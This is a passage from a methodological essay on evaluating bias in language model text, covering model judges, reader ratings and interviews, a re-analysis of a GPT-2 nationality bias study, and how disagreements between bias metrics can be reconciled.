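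Fewer than half of GPT-3.5's statements were correct as written. Nearly 20% of those from the Jewish survey and over 30% of those from the LGBTQ+ survey expressed a stereotype that the respondent had not mentioned. Many of these were stock phrases such as "are greedy". Other statements reversed what people had reported, turning lesbians' accounts of being catcalled into "Lesbians catcall others". Felkner and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 was not a suitable replacement for annotators from the community.

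Newer models do better at recognizing antisemitism. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) gave eight open models a written policy defining antisemitism, and Llama 3.1 70B outperformed a GPT-3.5 model fine-tuned for the task. Halevy and colleagues also saw potential in GPT-4o but found that it needed substantial improvement, partly because the models they tested had a limited grasp of historical context and antisemitic symbols.

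Neither study repeated the survey task, and today's leading models are stronger than any of these models, so GPT-3.5's error rates are a poor guide to how a current model would perform. The reason for asking the community still holds, because a model that fills gaps with familiar stereotypes can't reveal the ones outsiders don't know about.

### Human consensus as the standard

These comparisons mostly treat people's labels as correct, which is harder to justify when people disagree. For *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026), an expert and a second coder labelled posts using 26 categories of antisemitism. Their kappa was about 0.72 for whether a post was antisemitic, but it exceeded 0.4 in only 16 of the categories, partly because some had few posts. In the TikTok study, an expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 96.3% of the comments on which the crowd was unanimous,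 but on only 71.8% of the others. A judge that differs from the majority on a disputed comment may therefore just be giving the same label as the minority.

People can also agree on a wrong answer. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three trained people and five language models label messages that teachers had sent to an AI system. They could give each message one or more of 72 codes, such as "Grading". Overlap was the number of codes two coders shared, divided by the number that either had used. If one coder chose "Grading" and "Unit Planning" and another chose only "Grading", the overlap would be 0.5. Overlap averaged 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and models.

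The models were worse by the usual standard. But an education expert then compared pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them. The expert had a preference in 515 comparisons between a person and a model, and preferred the person's set in 51.5% of them and the model's in 48.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Results varied widely between models, with Claude Opus 4.8 winning 58.8% of its comparisons and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 37.3%.

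Some of the human coders' agreement seems to have come from a shared habit of using codes too sparingly. For example, they agreed fairly well on when to use "Entire Lesson Planning", but in disputed cases the expert endorsed that code 56% of the time when a model had applied it and 32% of the time when a person had. Low agreement with people is therefore not enough to reject a model as a judge without looking at the texts on which they differ.

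The result applies less clearly to judgements of harm. Someone with a doctorate in education is qualified to say what a teacher is asking for, but no degree qualifies one person to say how blind people experience the sentence about the coffee. Disabled readers disagreed about that sentence. Even for teachers' messages, Liu and colleagues had only one expert, and they acknowledge that another might have agreed with the human coders.

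The models also did badly on codes that depended on unstated intentions. For "Tiered Scaffolding" (adapting support to students' levels), the expert endorsed 86% of the human coders' disputed uses and 27% of the models'. Condescension is often unstated too. Even if experts liked a model judge's ratings as much as people's on average, the judge could still be too lenient about one group.

A blind comparison would be useful in studies of bias. Researchers could show several members of a group a model's rating and reason beside a human reader's, without saying which is which, and ask which they prefer.

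### Tests before using a judge

When a judge compares two texts, researchers should run each pair in both orders. If the judge picks the first text 60% of the time regardless of content, and the texts about group A always come first, it will appear to prefer them by 20 percentage points. Using both orders equally often removes this difference, and the share of pairs in which the judge's choice changes with the order shows how unreliable it is.

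The order of the possible answers can also affect a judge's choice. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had four judges decide whether a text pointed to the first of two people, the second, or neither. They used 3,822 texts, chosen so that each option was equally common according to another model's labels. GPT-5.4 chose the first person for 25.6% of the texts and the second for 24.5%. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first for 15.1% and the second for 29.7%, which suggests a preference for the second option.

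Researchers can next test the judge by swapping group names in sentences that would demean any group, such as a comparison with vermin. If the judge's ratings average 4.6 with group A's name and 4.1 with group B's, it rates the same insults as less serious when they target B. Stereotypes need a separate test because their meaning depends on the group. A remark that someone is good with money may be harmless about most characters but repeats an old prejudice about a Jewish one. For such sentences, researchers can check whether the judge's ratings change as much as readers' ratings do when the name changes.

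The effect of a name swap needs a baseline, as with counterfactual prompts. When Ryu and colleagues added a realistic mixture of typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation, GPT-5.4 changed 2.1% of its decisions and Llama 3.1 8B changed 12.3%. Across the four judges, changes from "neither" to one of the two people were significantly more common than the reverse, so messy text can make a model look more biased than it is.

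Researchers also need to measure agreement with readers separately for each group. This invented example shows why, with ratings from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful):

| | Readers' ratings of three texts | Judge's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Group B | 3, 4, 5 | 4, 4, 4 |

The correlation over all six texts is 0.77, although the judge's scores depend only on the group's name. The average gap in its scores is also correct, at 2 points. But if the developer fixed the model so that the texts about B became as harmless as those about A, this judge's scores would still show a gap of 2.

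Smaller groups within a community may need their own check. In the LGBTQ+ survey, about 77% of GPT-3.5's statements about gay people were usable as written or after grammatical corrections, compared with 53% of its statements about lesbians.

Finally, researchers should repeat the ratings with a judge from another developer to reveal mistakes peculiar to the first judge, particularly if the first judge belongs to the same family as the model under test. A judge doesn't always favour its own model, though. In the study by Nikeghbal and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B was both a judge and one of the 11 models under test, and with the bias prompt, it gave itself the highest bias rate in the main test.

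However, using a judge from another developer doesn't guarantee an independent opinion. In the ratings that Le Jeune and colleagues collected, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 agreed with Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 90% of pairs, but with OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano on only 69%. Agreement between judges is still informative. In the study of teachers' messages, when only one of the five models applied a code, human coders had also applied it 12% of the time, compared with 63% when all five did. But 32% of the codes that people had chosen were not applied by any of the models. Readers should therefore also see a random sample of the texts that every judge called harmless.

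## Interviewing readers, with the nationality study as the main case

A reader who rates an article about Tunisia 2 out of 5 may object to an insult, to the terrorism it reports or just to its grammar, and the rating alone doesn't show which. In an interview, the researcher can ask for the reason, and may also learn that the reader misunderstood the question or judged the article by comparison with the one before it. But interviews usually involve too few people to show how common each reason is. Readers also don't always know why they gave a rating, and may invent a plausible explanation when asked.

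### Preparing the questions

Researchers mostly use semi-structured interviews. They bring a guide with topics and open questions, but can change the order or follow up on an unexpected answer. *Perspective Mapping*, a tutorial on interviewing, treats the guide as a minimum set of questions and recommends having only a few main ones, to leave time to explore the answers. It also suggests asking people from the community for feedback on the questions, and doing a trial interview to find unclear wording and time it. According to *How to use and assess qualitative research methods*, researchers usually revise their topics during the early interviews as they learn more.

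*Series*, a practical guide to qualitative research, warns interviewers not to steer people towards their own view. "Why did you find this story condescending?" assumes that the reader did. It is safer to show readers a story and their rating of it, ask what led to the rating, and then ask whether anything about how the story portrayed the group bothered them. The stories should include some where the reader's rating differed from the automatic score and a few where the two matched, since a reader can give the same rating as a program for a different reason.

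### When to reveal who wrote a text

Readers who know that a program wrote a text may rate the program instead of the text. *Readers more likely to distrust news from AI articles* (2024) reports on a University of Kansas study in which people trusted news less the more they thought AI had contributed to it. Researchers should therefore reveal the source only after the ratings are complete.

The interview is a good time to tell readers which texts a program wrote, because the researcher can watch how their views change. The researcher should first ask them to guess which texts those are and to explain their guesses. Once readers know the answer, they can easily believe that they noticed all along.

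### From recordings to themes

Software can produce a first transcript, which a researcher then corrects against the recording. Harvey and colleagues removed identifying details from their transcripts, deleted the recordings and stored the consent forms separately. They also let participants check their quotations for anything that might identify them.

The next step is thematic analysis, which means labelling passages with codes and grouping the codes into recurring themes. *Feasibility and acceptability of “LiCPain” pilot randomised controlled trial*, an interview study about a treatment for cancer pain, follows the six steps of the psychologists Braun and Clarke. The researchers read the transcripts, coded them, combined the codes into provisional themes, checked those themes against all the material, defined and named them, and wrote up the results.

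In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) used this kind of analysis to study how GPT-4's stories portrayed Indian cultures. Nine people discussed stories about their own regions in focus groups, and 15 more individually marked and explained mistakes. One person pointed out that a story presented khakhra, a ready-to-eat snack, as a freshly cooked breakfast. The researchers condensed 18 codes into seven themes, including cultural inaccuracy, cliché and oversimplification. One researcher then recoded all the material to check that the themes covered it.

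These themes became categories for a larger study, in which 108 people from across India checked 540 stories by six models for errors and found at least one in 88% of them. Bhagat and colleagues also turned the errors into factual questions, and the models answered 76.9% of the English ones correctly. This suggests that the stories often contained errors about facts that the models could give correctly when asked directly.

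Bhagat and colleagues didn't compute a kappa because they used reflexive thematic analysis, in which coding is an interpretation and researchers discuss their differences instead of counting them. *We'll have to see how it works*, an interview study of AI research in healthcare, omits agreement statistics for the same reason. Kappa is more useful once the codes are fixed and researchers want to count how often each one occurs. Researchers who don't use kappa can publish their codes with example passages so that others can judge the interpretation.

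A theme is more convincing if the researchers have looked for people who contradict it. *Strategies for increasing impact, engagement, and accessibility in HIV prevention programs* calls this disconfirming case analysis, a search for contrary accounts and for other explanations of the main themes. *Integrating social identity theory and family systems theory* shows how this can change a result. Its researchers suspected that families gave support only in return for conformity, but they used the code "conditional" only where an account contained an explicit condition or clearly linked support to conformity. They kept accounts that didn't fit, such as one from a participant who described a very open family, and narrowed their definitions accordingly.

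Language models can help code interviews, but they may miss what makes an interview useful. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026), a study of research on how people interact with robots, found that models' themes partly matched those of human analysts. They matched less well on abstract themes and themes that depended on social context, and the models' codes tended to paraphrase what people had said. If a reader says that Tunisia seemed worse after the articles about Ireland, a paraphrase only repeats the remark. A researcher might code it as "contrast between countries" and then look for the same effect in other interviews.

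### How the nationality study chose its countries

The best-known study to combine readers' ratings of nationality bias with interviews concerns GPT-2, a model from 2019, and builds on an earlier study by the same researchers. In that earlier study, *Nationality Bias in Text Generation*, Venkit, Gautam and colleagues (2023) had GPT-2 write 100 stories for each of 193 nationalities, starting with words such as "The French people are". They scored the sentiment of the stories with VADER, a program that uses a word list. The average score was highest for France (0.375) and lowest for South Sudan (−0.728).

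Stories about countries with higher incomes and more internet users tended to be more positive. Venkit and colleagues report that sentiment correlates with economic status at 0.935 and with internet users at 0.818. They probably calculated these figures from group averages rather than from 193 separate countries, because the published averages for four income groups and five internet groups reproduce them almost exactly. One of the internet groups is labelled "NA", which usually means data are missing. Averaging hides the variation within each group, so the correlations across individual countries may be much weaker.

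For the study with readers, Venkit and colleagues chose ten countries by combining internet population, GDP and VADER score. The high-scoring countries were France, Finland, Ireland, San Marino and the United Kingdom, and the low-scoring ones were Libya, Sierra Leone, Sudan, Tunisia and Afghanistan. The choice doesn't follow the criteria neatly. San Marino has only about 34,000 inhabitants, so it can't have qualified on internet population, and Afghanistan replaced South Sudan, which had the lowest VADER score.

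### Ten readers and 600 articles

The readers were ten graduate students at Pennsylvania State University, aged 21 to 29. The researchers recruited them because they were easy to reach. Three were White, six Asian and one Hispanic. The article doesn't give their nationalities, so it is unclear whether any of them judged a portrayal of their own country.

Each country had 60 articles, 30 by GPT-2 and 30 from English-language newspapers and magazines. Each student read 120 articles, apparently all those about one high-scoring and one low-scoring country, so about two people judged each article. The students didn't know who or what had written each article. They rated its overall tone and its portrayal of the country from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive). They also answered, yes or no, whether it contained "unreasonable, rude, or disrespectful" content about the country and whether it contained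 very hateful or aggressive content.

These are the ratings of how the articles portrayed the countries, with averages calculated from the counts:

| Rating | High-scoring, GPT-2 | High-scoring, human | Low-scoring, GPT-2 | Low-scoring, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 102 | 44 |
| 2 | 60 | 36 | 117 | 74 |
| 3 | 123 | 183 | 62 | 118 |
| 4 | 56 | 45 | 22 | 46 |
| 5 | 53 | 33 | 2 | 21 |
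| **Average** | **3.29** | **3.18** | **2.03** | **2.76** |

For the high-scoring countries, readers rated the two sources almost the same (3.28 and 3.17 in the article, which seems to have rounded down). For the low-scoring countries, they rated GPT-2's articles as clearly more negative than the human-written ones.

The paper reports an average score of 2.97 for human-written articles about the low-scoring countries, but the correct figure is 2.76. The researchers may have reported the average for human-written articles in both groups, which is 2.97. With the correct figure, the gap between GPT-2 and human writers is about 0.72 points instead of 0.94, which is about a quarter smaller but still substantial.

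### Differences between countries

Venkit and colleagues also subtracted the average rating of the human-written articles from that of GPT-2's articles for each country. The average of these differences in the low-scoring group is −0.74, which fits the corrected gap. The table compares them with the same subtraction for the VADER scores in the earlier paper:

| Country | Readers: GPT-2 minus human | VADER: GPT-2 minus human |
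|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | −1.36 | −0.93 |
| Tunisia | −1.13 | −0.79 |
| Sudan | −0.77 | −0.78 |
| Libya | −0.45 | −0.78 |
| Afghanistan | +0.01 | not published |
| United Kingdom | −0.15 | +0.19 |
| France | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| Ireland | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| San Marino | +0.34 | −0.26 |
| Finland | +0.49 | −0.25 |

Afghanistan's +0.01 means that readers saw almost no added negativity in GPT-2's articles about the country compared with human-written ones. GPT-2 could still have portrayed Afghanistan badly, because subtracting the human baseline shows only what the model adds to existing news coverage. If GPT-2's articles and the human-written ones both averaged 2.0, the difference would be 0 even though both were negative. A country averaging 1.8 in GPT-2's articles and 3.2 in human-written ones would get −1.4. Judging the portrayal itself would require both averages, which Venkit and colleagues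 didn't publish for individual countries.

The adjectives in the articles make Afghanistan's result more puzzling. The most common ones in GPT-2's articles about the country included "military" and "political", while those in the human-written articles included "new", "good" and "international". One reader reported being extremely careful with articles about Afghanistan, to keep existing impressions out of the ratings. This caution could have pulled both averages towards the middle, but one reader's remark isn't enough to show that it did.

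VADER's scores and the readers' ratings both show that GPT-2 was much more negative than human writers about Sierra Leone, Tunisia, Sudan and Libya, and they put the four in the same order. They differ on whether GPT-2 was more negative or more positive than human writers about Finland, San Marino and the United Kingdom. The correlation is 0.76 across all nine countries but −0.81 among the five high-scoring ones, so most of the overall agreement comes from the gap between the low-scoring and high-scoring countries. The negative correlation is weak evidence because it rests on five countries, and because VADER scored the whole text while readers judged how it portrayed the country. However, readers also rated the overall tone, and those ratings have the opposite sign from VADER's scores for the same three countries.

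### What the readers said

After the ratings, Venkit and colleagues interviewed the students on Zoom for 30 to 45 minutes each. They first asked how the students had understood the study and the four questions, then what impressions they had of the countries and whether these had affected the ratings. Finally, they revealed the sources and asked whether this changed the students' views. They transcribed the recordings with software, corrected the transcripts by hand and looked for themes, some of which they had in mind from the start.

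Some readers discussed the influence of their prior opinions. One whose knowledge of Afghanistan came from the media called this view skewed, though not overly negative. Others tried to set their opinions aside. These remarks show that readers knew their opinions might influence them, but they don't show how much the ratings changed as a result. The researchers could have tested for a link by asking people about each country before they read anything.

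One reader said that the passages brought home "how bad the situation seems to be there". Another thought of San Marino as somewhere to visit. Venkit and colleagues conclude that biased texts shaped readers' impressions of the countries, but other interviews don't fit this well. The articles about Libya largely confirmed what one reader already believed, and another reader got no impression from the texts because their source was unknown. The interviews support a narrower claim, that some readers felt the articles had affected them. They can't separate the effect of GPT-2's articles from that of the human-written ones, since everyone read both.

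Ratings also depended on what people had just read. One student described using slightly different scales for Ireland and Tunisia. An article about a fairly mild problem in Ireland could get a 1 or 2, while the articles about Tunisia covered terrorism and coups. This would lower Ireland's ratings relative to a common scale and narrow the gap between the countries. Another student felt worse about Tunisia after reading about Ireland, which could widen the gap. The comparison between GPT-2 and human writers is less vulnerable to these shifts, because their articles about each country were mixed together. Researchers could test for such shifts by varying the order of the countries and repeating a few articles later.

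The readers understood the task differently. One thought the researchers wanted to detect hate speech, another that they were studying how sentiment relates to the other ratings, and a third that they were comparing perceptions of two countries in news articles. Agreement was low, with kappas from 0.18 to 0.38. Venkit and colleagues attribute this to different interpretations of the questions, which is plausible, though there could be other reasons. Some questions worked as intended. For example, readers distinguished an article's tone from its portrayal of the country, and used the question about hateful content for more serious cases than the one about disrespect.

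No reader identified the articles as AI-generated until the interviewer raised the subject. Several then said they had noticed bad grammar or sentences that didn't belong together. Some had found passages hard to follow before they learned the source, so these criticisms weren't all hindsight. The paper attributes almost the same sentence about grammar mistakes to two participants. If that is an error, one fewer participant supports this theme than it seems.

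Venkit and colleagues report another theme, that articles about low-scoring countries read like news and those about high-scoring countries read like opinion pieces. The news style could make negative claims more believable. But one of the quotations they use to support this theme partly contradicts it, because the reader found more judgement and sentiment in GPT-2's articles about Tunisia. Searching for contrary cases would have led them to ask whether the news style came from the country or from the human-written articles in the same set.

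### Disrespect behind equal averages

The paper describes the ratings of texts by GPT-2 and by human writers as similar for the high-scoring countries. The average ratings are similar, but the table of ratings shows that GPT-2's texts were rated negative more often (68 of 300 ratings, compared with 46 of 307) and also positive more often (109 compared with 78). These differences nearly cancel out in the average.

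The yes-or-no questions show a problem that the averages hide. These are the numbers of "yes" answers:

| | GPT-2 | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring countries, disrespectful | 41 | 11 |
| High-scoring countries, hateful | 9 | 5 |
| Low-scoring countries, disrespectful | 47 | 32 |
| Low-scoring countries, hateful | 23 | 16 |

For the high-scoring countries, readers reported disrespectful content in about 14% of their ratings of GPT-2's articles, compared with under 4% for the human-written ones. The difference is smaller for the low-scoring countries, where the rates are about 15% for GPT-2's articles and 11% for the human-written ones.

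The article nevertheless emphasizes the low-scoring countries and calls their differences in both disrespect and hateful content highly significant. But its p-value for hateful content is 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The counts provide even weaker evidence, with p-values of about 0.08 for disrespect and 0.26 for hateful content if every rating is treated as independent. The article reports 4.89 × 10⁻¹⁸ for disrespect, which may be a copying mistake because it is almost the same as the p-value for ratings of how the country comes across (4.87 × 10⁻¹⁸).

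The interviews are a reason for caution about even the clear difference between 41 and 11. The question covered "unreasonable" as well as rude or disrespectful content, and one reader couldn't judge what was unreasonable without knowing the facts. Another complained that GPT-2's text went in "like 5 different directions". Some readers may therefore have answered "yes" because an article made no sense, not because it insulted Finland. Separate questions about nonsense and disrespect would have shown which reason they had.

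### How far the result reaches

Poor writing may also have lowered GPT-2's ratings on the five-point scale. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap for the low-scoring countries, because GPT-2's average for the other countries was no lower than that of human writers. The prompt is another possible cause. "The Tunisian people are" is the start of a generalization about a people, while a news article may be about a trade agreement and hardly describe anyone. A fairer comparison would use human-written texts that start with the same words, or have a model write news articles from the same headlines.

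The study's roughly 1,200 ratings also contain less information than 1,200 independent ratings would, because they come from ten people, and an unusually strict reader affects 120 of them. Treating each country as one observation gives a more cautious estimate. For the low-scoring group, the average difference of −0.74 has a 95% interval from about −1.4 to −0.1. The low-scoring countries did 0.85 points worse than the high-scoring ones, with an interval from about 0.2 to 1.5. Both intervals exclude zero, so the main result holds, but it is far less certain than a p-value of 10⁻¹⁸ implies. These intervals are also rough, because the researchers didn't choose the countries at random.

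Nobody read articles about the other 183 countries, so the study can't show what readers would have noticed in articles about countries with middling VADER scores, including any whose people GPT-2 insulted in neutral words. It supports the conclusion that GPT-2 wrote more harshly than the English-language press about several countries that VADER had already flagged.

Later models write friendlier text, as Zhu and colleagues found with ChatGPT, but a similar pattern remains. Kamruzzaman and Kim, in *Exploring Changes in Nation Perception with Nationality-Assigned Personas in LLMs*, told five language models to answer as people of 193 nationalities. The models tended to favour Western European countries and treated Eastern European, Latin American and African ones more negatively, although each persona raised the standing of its own region.

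### Other ways to use human interpretation

An audit can use human judgement without interviewing anyone. Babonnaud, Delouche and Lahlouh did this in *The Bias that Lies Beneath*, which presents a protocol from a Swedish AI workshop. They had a small Mistral model complete sentences that contrast two groups, describe the same person with different names or nationalities, and plan and write stories about people in certain jobs. The model labelled or scored its own answers for bias and gave reasons, and people reviewed both. Nurses and assistants in the stories were consistently women, and engineers were men in more than two thirds of cases.

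The audit is quick to run, but Babonnaud and colleagues don't state how many people reviewed the answers or how often they agreed. The reviewers also saw the model's labels, which may have influenced them. Some interpretations needed a second opinion. For example, the model wrote that homosexual people "have differences in daily life, while heterosexual live similarly", and the researchers read this as portraying heterosexual lives as monotonous. Other readers might think it portrays homosexual people as abnormal. Interviewing a few readers would have shown whether either interpretation was common.

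*Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs* uses statistics to find passages worth interpreting. Desimone and Alonso Alemany (2026), in *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs*, generated pairs of Spanish stories, for example about a blind woman and a woman with glasses who each have a work meeting. A program grouped phrases that contain the same basic words and gave each group a score:

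association score = log (phrase's share of the text about disabled characters / its share of the comparison text)

A phrase that makes up 24 of every 100,000 phrases about disabled characters and 5 of every 100,000 in the comparison stories scores 1.57 with natural logarithms. "Turned into an inspiration" had that score, while "shared laughs" scored −0.97 because it was more common in the comparison stories. The program removed words that merely name a disability, then ranked three-sentence passages by the total score of their phrases.

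This ranking could help find clichés that sentiment programs count as praise. But "inclusive and accessible" also scored high, and many disabled readers may not object to it. Desimone and Alonso Alemany therefore want experts and affected communities to judge the passages, though they don't report any such judgements. The highest-ranked passages would be useful in interviews, where readers could explain which phrases they object to and why. But these passages can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, because the program picked them for being extreme.

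Group discussions can reveal disagreements that individual interviews would miss. Havens, Terras and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias*, trained classifiers to find gender stereotypes and omissions in the University of Edinburgh's archive catalogue. They then held a two-hour workshop with ten archivists, librarians and other staff who work with the collections. The staff discussed whether they agreed with the labels, how they would use them and what information was missing. They later checked the transcript and could comment on the researchers' 15 observations before publication.

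The best classifier had an F1 score of 0.76 against the training labels, while the people who had labelled the texts averaged only 0.43 against each other. The workshop helped to explain why the task was hard. One catalogue entry mentioned a woman's interest in housekeeping and was labelled "stereotype". One participant thought the label might do her an injustice if housekeeping had been her life's mission. Another thought the stereotype was instead in the phrase "general interests", which reduced her reading on several subjects. The discussion showed that they were judging different words, whereas a score for the label would show only whether they agreed.

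Participants also objected to removing gendered words, a change that many bias researchers consider an improvement, because "Mrs." may be the only clue to a woman's identity in old records. They wanted to use the classifiers to find entries for a person to review, and showed little interest in charts of the classifiers' errors. Some found the discussion "intimidating" and "self-revealing", perhaps because they were judging their own institution's catalogue in front of colleagues. Private interviews afterwards could have let them say what they had held back.

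People's interpretations also depend on their backgrounds, an influence qualitative researchers call positionality. Many of these researchers publish a statement about how their identity and experience may have affected their analysis. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) investigated what such a statement might look like for a language model. They had three small open models summarize 154 interviews in which Black and white Americans told their life stories, and measured how the summaries changed the wording, emotions and themes.

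Three psychology researchers read eight of the interviews in full and assessed the summaries. They found that the models often left out or played down painful events, such as a brother's death. A summary of another interview attributed "hatred for white people" to a Black interviewee who had described having few positive interactions with them. Someone who read only the summary would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

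The automatic measures and the experts' ratings didn't always match. On a measure based on word vectors, all three models' summaries of Black men's stories were warmer than the original interviews. Yet the experts rated the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's summaries as less warm for Black interviewees than for white ones (2.25 and 2.75 out of 4), and less warm for men than for women. These results aren't directly comparable, because the word-vector measure tracks the change from the interview, while the experts rated the finished summary. The experts' ratings cover only eight people, and agreement between the experts was an average kappa of 0.44.

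Subbiah and colleagues recommend that researchers who use a model to help interpret interviews publish a profile of the model's tendencies. This is especially important in a study of bias, because a model that turns painful experiences into stories of resilience could remove the complaints the researchers hoped to hear. Researchers could check for this by comparing a sample of the model's summaries with the full transcripts.

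## Combining scores, ratings and interviews into one finding

A study of the story assistant that seems to make older characters helpless may produce a gap in automatic scores, a gap in readers' ratings and several themes from interviews. Mixed-methods researchers call a conclusion drawn from all of these a metainference. *Framework for types of metainferences in mixed methods research* (Younas, Fàbregues and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an overall conclusion with insights that neither quantitative nor qualitative evidence could provide alone.

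The results don't have to agree. In *Beyond integration*, Krumsvik and Johansen (2026) distinguish conflicts caused by a fault in the study, which researchers should correct, from conflicts that remain when both parts of the study are sound. The second kind can be a finding, for example if the scores measured different aspects of the stories from those the readers noticed. To tell the two kinds apart, researchers have to identify possible causes of the conflict and test them.

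### Scores and readers both find a gap

Suppose the assistant writes 100 stories about older characters and 100 about younger ones. A sentiment program flags 20 of the stories about older characters as negative, and readers also object to 20 of those 100. Neither the program nor the readers flag any stories about younger characters. Both methods find a gap of 20 percentage points between the two groups, which looks like strong confirmation.

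But the program may have flagged stories about funerals, while the readers objected to cheerful stories in which a grandchild has to buy an older character's train ticket. In that case, only the readers' result supports the claim about helplessness. Researchers can check by comparing the two sets of flagged stories. If the sets are largely the same, both the program and the readers could still be reacting to sadder plots, so researchers also need to check whether the gap remains among stories with similar plots.

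### Only the scores show a gap

Suppose sentiment scores are clearly lower for stories about older characters, but readers' ratings of how respectful the stories are differ by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. The sentiment program may be reacting to the word "old", which can be checked by scoring neutral sentences that contain it. Or the stories may mention illness more often, and readers may consider that realistic. Interviews can reveal whether they do.

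There may also be too few ratings to detect a gap. With 50 independent ratings per group and a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% interval around an observed gap of 0.1 runs from about −0.3 to 0.5. These ratings are consistent with a true gap of 0.4, so it would be wrong to report that readers saw no difference.

### Only readers see a gap

If readers find the older characters less capable but sentiment scores are the same for both groups, the stories are probably polite but condescending towards the older characters. But readers who expect older people to be helpless may also notice and remember the scenes that fit that expectation.

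Researchers can ask readers to mark the sentences behind their ratings and turn these into a definition, such as "another character completes an ordinary task for the main character". Other people then count how often this happens in a new random sample. If it happens equally often to characters of all ages, the readers' expectations are the more likely explanation for the ratings. Researchers could test that by changing only the characters' ages and collecting new ratings.

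*Using quantitative and qualitative data in health services research* (Moffatt, White and colleagues, 2006) describes a similar conflict in a trial where advisers helped people over 60 claim welfare benefits they were entitled to. Questionnaires on health, anxiety and social support showed almost no effect among 126 participants, but the 25 interviewees were positive. Those who had received extra money described being able to afford transport and worrying less about bills.

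The researchers checked both parts for faults. The trial was too small to detect modest effects, and 14% of those entitled to money had not received any by the first follow-up. The interviewees were broadly similar to the other participants, and 35 people who had received extra money or other help gave similar accounts in short interviews. Moffatt and colleagues concluded that the two parts conflicted largely because the questionnaires didn't cover what people valued, such as being able to pay for help and stay independent. This is plausible, but the interviews can't show how people would have fared without the advice.

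### Readers divide along group lines

Suppose older readers give the stories an average harm rating of 3.8 out of 5 and younger readers give them 2.2. A panel with equal numbers of both would average 3.0, and one with four younger readers for every older one would average 2.5. The overall average therefore depends on whom the researchers recruited.

In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), men, women and non-binary or transgender people differed in how they perceived bias in ChatGPT. The non-binary and transgender participants noted condescending and stereotypical answers.

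The next step is to check whether readers within each group agree. An average of 3.8 from older readers could hide a split between seven who gave a 5 and three who gave a 1. Interviews with people on both sides can show whether they noticed different things or judged the same thing differently. If the study claims that older people find the stories demeaning, their ratings are more direct evidence than other readers' ratings. Readers of any age can count scenes to test a claim that older characters need help more often.

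### Why neither side wins automatically

Readers may be wrong when they disagree with a program. They can be prejudiced or tired, and their ratings can depend on what they have just read, as with the student who judged Ireland and Tunisia on different scales.

Readers can also miss a bias that appears only across many texts, each of which may be unobjectionable. Suppose a model makes 90% of its nurses women. Someone who reads three of its stories about nurses will find three women 73% of the time, but would also do so 12.5% of the time if the model made only half its nurses women. A program that counts pronouns in a thousand such stories will find the pattern easily.

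Scores don't automatically outweigh ratings or interviews, even when several scores are consistent with each other. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave models questionnaires on sexism and racism. Models that scored higher on one tended to score higher on the other (a correlation of 0.47), as theory predicts. But the scores correlated only weakly or negatively with the models' behaviour in related tasks.

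### Automatic measures that disagree with one another

*Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics* (Felkner, Lim and May, 2025) compares two kinds of measure using the same stereotypes, taken from the LGBTQ+ survey behind WinoQueer. A token-probability measure tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to the same sentence about another group. An entailment measure tests whether a model infers the stereotype from a person's identity, such as inferring "James is a danger to children" from "James is queer".

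One study tried eight ways of turning entailment results into a bias score and compared each with the token-probability score, using three versions each of six models. The highest *R*² was 0.328, so one measure accounted for at most a third of the variation in the other. For the simplest entailment score, the published figures give an *R*² of about 0.08. The entailment scores also often differed from each other. Only 5 of the 28 pairs had an *R*² above 0.5, and in two of those five pairs the scores had very similar definitions.

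The choice of measure can decide whether an attempt to reduce bias seems to have worked. These are some of the scores before and after further training on tweets from the LGBTQ+ community, where 50 is ideal and higher scores mean more stereotyping:

| Model | Token probability, before | After | Entailment, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base Uncased | 74.5 | 41.1 | 62.5 | 51.4 |
| BERT Large Cased | 70.7 | 56.9 | 63.2 | 70.7 |
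| GPT-2 Medium | 55.8 | 38.7 | 59.9 | 72.4 |

By token probability, stereotyping fell in all three models. By entailment, it rose in two of them.

It is unclear how much of this comes from the measures. Felkner and colleagues had to train each model on about 400,000 general examples before the entailment test, so the two scores come from different versions of the model. Neither score reflects the size of a difference. If a model gives the stereotype a probability of 0.002 for a gay person and 0.001 for a straight one, this counts the same in the simplest entailment score as probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

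The models were also small and old, but similar disagreements appear with newer ones. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) reports that ten audit instruments detected bias in ten frontier models but ranked the models differently. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked models differently. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, the benchmark of ambiguous situations, resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests. An improvement in BBQ accuracy may therefore partly reflect better reasoning, yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result developers publish with a new commercial model.

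Desai and colleagues point out that two benchmarks can disagree because they define a concept in different but valid ways. Averaging their scores would hide that difference. It makes more sense to state which part of the harm each score measures and check that score against readers' judgements of the same part.

### Whether both parts judge the same texts

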